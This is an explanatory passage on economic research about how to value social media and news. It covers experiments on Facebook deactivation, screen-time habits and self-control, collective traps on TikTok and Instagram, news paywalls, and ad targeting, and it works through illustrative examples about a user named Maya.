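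After the four weeks, people who had left Facebook wanted up to 14% less money than the control group to stay off it for longer, and they went on using it less. If they had found life without it better than they expected, the original valuations were too high. If they had merely lost the habit, their preferences had changed and both valuations could be right. Either way, a fall from $100 to $86 leaves most of the measured surplus in place. The trial can't show how a month away would have affected the people who wanted more than $102 to leave, who presumably valued Facebook the most.

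### Separating habit from poor self-control

Habit and poor self-control can both keep people on an app, but they have different implications for welfare. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines a habit as use today that increases a person's demand tomorrow, and a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance. A self-control problem is an internality, but a habit such as playing the piano need not be.

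About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time in the spring and summer of 2020. Allcott and colleagues studied their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Because the bonus was temporary, any reduction that lasted after it ended would suggest habit. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, so participants who set one presumably wanted to limit their own future use.

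The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was in force. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the following three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the final weeks, 78% of people with the tool still had limits that would have restricted their earlier level of use.

On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, and a fifth would give up more than $10. These amounts are approximate because the researchers carried out the choices of only 0.2% of participants. But few people would pay anything to restrict their use if they thought all of it was worthwhile.

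### From 22 minutes to 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, a fall of 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because, in their model, giving in to temptation today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. The model represents habit as a stock s, which builds up with use x:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ).

Here each period t lasts three weeks, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the habit carries over to the next period.

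A simplified version shows roughly where the 48 minutes come from. Suppose that each unit of habit adds k minutes to daily use, and that people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit. The bonus cut use by 56 minutes and then, through habit alone, by 19, so kρ = 19/56 = 0.34. The remaining fall of 12 minutes must equal 0.34 × (56ρ + 19), which gives ρ = 0.29. If use falls by 22 minutes and stays lower, the habit weakens until the total fall is

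22 / (1 − kρ/(1 − ρ)) = 22 / (1 − 0.34/0.71) ≈ 42 minutes.

The full model, which lets people pay some attention to their future habits, gives 48.

If habits magnify the effect in this way, the limits should have reduced use by more and more over the 12 weeks. Instead, the reduction shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that some participants may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, which could have hidden the growth. Still, the other 26 minutes depend on the model, unlike the 22 that come directly from the experiment.

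The estimate could also be too low, because Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed self-control problems completely, even though people could often override the limits after a delay. But people spent about half of the time the limits freed on other apps on the same phone, so they gained less time away from the screen than the headline figure implies.

The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the study began in the first months of the pandemic. They also differed widely, with 42% saying at the outset that they used their phones the right amount. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still attribute about a third of social media use to addiction in their policy brief *Digital addiction*, and urge policymakers to consider measures that help people act on their long-run preferences.

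Poor self-control distorts measures based on time more than it distorts the payments people ask for to leave. When Maya names a price for leaving for the next four weeks, she is deciding in advance, so she can allow for her tendency to scroll for too long if she knows about it. People in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most of them seem to have known roughly what to expect.

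The bonus also shows that an app's total value can be high even when much of the time spent on it is worth little. People gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour. Maya might want $80 to give up Facebook altogether, because ten minutes a day keep her in touch with her friends, but willingly give up the last half hour of scrolling for a dollar or two.

### When leaving alone costs more than leaving together

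The payment a person would accept to leave a platform measures what they would lose if everyone else stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measure can be misleading when a product harms people who don't use it. For example, a student without Instagram may miss the jokes and invitations that everyone around her has seen, so part of Instagram's value to her is protection from a harm that Instagram creates.

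In experiments on TikTok and Instagram, college students gave answers that had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the students gained from both platforms. When the researchers included the harm to non-users, the effect on welfare became negative. Many users can therefore want payment to quit a platform while others stay on it, and still prefer that it did not exist.

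The table uses invented amounts to show how both can be true. It gives Maya's well-being in dollars a month, compared with a world where nobody has the app.

| Situation | App that traps its users | App that benefits its users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | −$10 | +$30 |
| Everyone except Maya uses it | −$50 | −$10 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Payment Maya wants to leave alone | $40 | $40 |
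| Payment Maya wants if everyone leaves | −$10 | $30 |

Maya wants $40 to leave either app while everyone else stays. But she would pay $10 for everyone to leave the first app, and would want $30 if everyone left the second. If 100 students felt as she does, the standard measure would put each app's surplus at $4,000 a month, even though the first app makes them $1,000 worse off and the second makes them $3,000 better off.

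Each student would lose $40 by leaving the first app on her own, so no student can escape it just by being sensible. Even someone who never scrolled longer than she intended could be in this trap, so it is a different problem from poor self-control.

The value students place on everyone leaving a platform together is harder to measure than the value they place on leaving by themselves. Most have spent a few days offline while their friends stayed online, but few have seen a whole campus give up TikTok. They may imagine evenings of conversation, when in fact everyone would move to a similar app and feel the same pressure there. Some may also answer based on whether they think social media is good for society, and name an amount that has little to do with their own lives.

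The result may not extend to older users or to other platforms. Students live close together and care a lot about what their friends are doing, so being left out probably hurts them more than it would hurt someone who uses Facebook to buy second-hand furniture. The students' valuations also leave out people elsewhere who benefit from the platforms, such as a musician who finds an audience on TikTok. Still, because the two valuations can have opposite signs, the fact that users would demand a large payment to quit a platform while others stay doesn't prove that the platform makes them better off.

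Personalisation could make such a trap worse. If better ranking draws more of Maya's friends to an app, she loses more by staying away, even if she dislikes the app.

### What paywalls show about the value of news

For news, researchers can compare attention with actual payments. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) analyses every reader's web traffic and digital subscriptions at a large American city newspaper between 2020 and 2024. In a summary for Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, Price (2026) reports that the data cover 605 million visits to more than 126,000 articles. Readers met a paywall and had to subscribe to continue more than 55 million times, or about once every eleven visits.

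An example with invented numbers shows how payments and clicks can rank two stories differently.

| | Celebrity divorce | Council budget |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Readers who meet the paywall | 1,000 | 200 |
| Readers who then subscribe | 2 | 4 |
| Subscribers per 1,000 who meet it | 2 | 20 |

The budget story, despite having a fifth as many readers, brought in twice as many subscribers as the divorce story, so an editor who looked only at visits would undervalue it.

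This comparison is fair only if the paywall stops similar readers at both stories. A paywall that appeared only after someone had read ten articles in a month would mainly stop the newspaper's keenest readers, who might be more likely both to read about the council and to subscribe regardless of the story. Martin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using paywalls that appeared more or less at random.

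They conclude that readers are willing to pay for local reporting, and that measures based only on time spent substantially underestimate the value of "hard" news on subjects such as local politics and public health. A feed that learns from clicks and viewing time could therefore supply less of this news than readers' willingness to pay would justify, even without counting the benefit to their neighbours of an honest council.

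Martin and colleagues find that what readers pay for digital subscriptions does not cover the newspaper's staff costs, even in the sections that earn the most from subscriptions. They also use their model to estimate the subsidy the newspaper would need to expand its investigative reporting. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions still can't ignore clicks. Capozza and colleagues point out that publishers find new subscribers through social media and news aggregators, which rank articles by engagement.

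Clicks give too much weight to idle curiosity, but payments are also an imperfect measure of what readers want. A subscription opens the whole newspaper, so someone who subscribes after reaching the paywall on a story about the council may mainly want the sport and the crossword. Only one in five Americans pays for any online news, according to Capozza and colleagues. A person on a low income may value a story highly but be unable to afford a subscription, so payments give too much weight to the preferences of people with money to spare.

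This comparison of kinds of news doesn't show whether readers would pay more for articles that agree with them. They might, since the Reuters Institute found that people who prefer like-minded news are more likely than others to pay for news. Funding news through reader payments instead of clicks could therefore give readers more reporting on the council without making it less slanted.

### The price of personalisation itself

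The payment people want for leaving Facebook or TikTok reflects the value of the whole service, not just its personalised feed. Suppose Maya wants $80 to leave Facebook for four weeks. If she would want $70 to leave a version with a chronological feed, personalised ranking is worth $10 to her. If she would want only $20, it is worth $60. A researcher who knows only the $80 can't tell which is true.

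The estimates from shops measure the value of ranking, but only for goods with prices. The laboratory participants paid for a better algorithm to rank lotteries. Some of the closest evidence from social media is about advertisements, which platforms also choose by predicting how each user will respond.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, tested the effect of removing this targeting from Facebook. Their browser extension replaced many of one group's advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. For a control group, the extension went through the same process but put each person's own advertisements back. These two groups included 983 of the experiment's 1,810 participants.

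Over 19 weeks, people with untargeted advertisements spent 13% less active time on Facebook, a fall of 1.7 minutes a day. The payment they wanted for leaving Facebook for four weeks did not change significantly, but they gave their second valuation after six weeks, when their use had not yet fallen significantly. They might have lowered their valuations later, once they had noticed that the advertisements were worse, so these results don't establish that targeting keeps people on the platform without making it more valuable to them.

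The valuations were also imprecise, a general problem when estimating the value of one feature of a platform. Suppose people's valuations of Facebook have a standard deviation of $100, and a feature adds $10 to the average. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about $14, so the researchers would probably miss the effect. With 25,000 in each group, it is about $2.

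*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compares Facebook users who saw advertisements in their feeds with a random group whose feeds Facebook kept free of them for nine years. The researchers, several of whom worked for Meta, measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook and found no significant difference between the groups. This suggests that people mind advertisements less than they tend to say, but it doesn't show how much they value or dislike targeting, because the second group had no advertisements in their feeds, targeted or untargeted.

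Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also hid most advertisements from a separate group. Showing users 82% fewer advertisements raised their active time by only about 6%, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. If users barely respond to advertisements and value the platform about as much with them as without them, they may lose little when the company adds a few more. That would ease the worry that a platform could take back the benefits of better ranking by showing more advertisements. Facebook does seem to tailor the number of advertisements to the user, since lasting differences between people account for 67% of the daily variation in that number.

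Results for advertisements may be a poor guide to the value of personalised posts. Advertisements make up only about one in eight items in the Facebook feed, and few people open Facebook to see them. A month of badly matched posts would probably bother users much more than a month of badly matched advertisements.

The price people put on their own time gives another rough indication of what ranking is worth. Suppose ranking leads Maya to spend ten more minutes a day on Facebook, and she values those minutes at $2.50 an hour, the rate many people in the screen-time experiment accepted for giving up their use. Over four weeks, the extra time is worth about $12 to her. Ranking may also improve the minutes she would have spent there anyway, and that improvement could be worth far more. But if she spends the extra ten minutes because of poor self-control, they could make her worse off.

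People may also need to try a setting before they can say how much it is worth to them. Farronato (2026), in *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, registered a trial of about 1,500 Americans that would switch personalised advertising on or off at Google, Meta and Amazon. Participants would name the payment they wanted for using the setting they liked less. Some of those who asked for $25 or less would be paid $25 to use it for two weeks, and everyone would then name a price again. Another group would receive only instructions for changing the settings, to test whether people keep a setting they dislike because they don't know how to change it.

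Researchers could use the same design to put a price on a ranked feed. They would ask people how much they would need to be paid to use a chronological feed for a month, switch some of them to one for that month, and then ask again. If the second amount was much lower than the first, people had either overestimated what ranking did for them or grown used to not having it.
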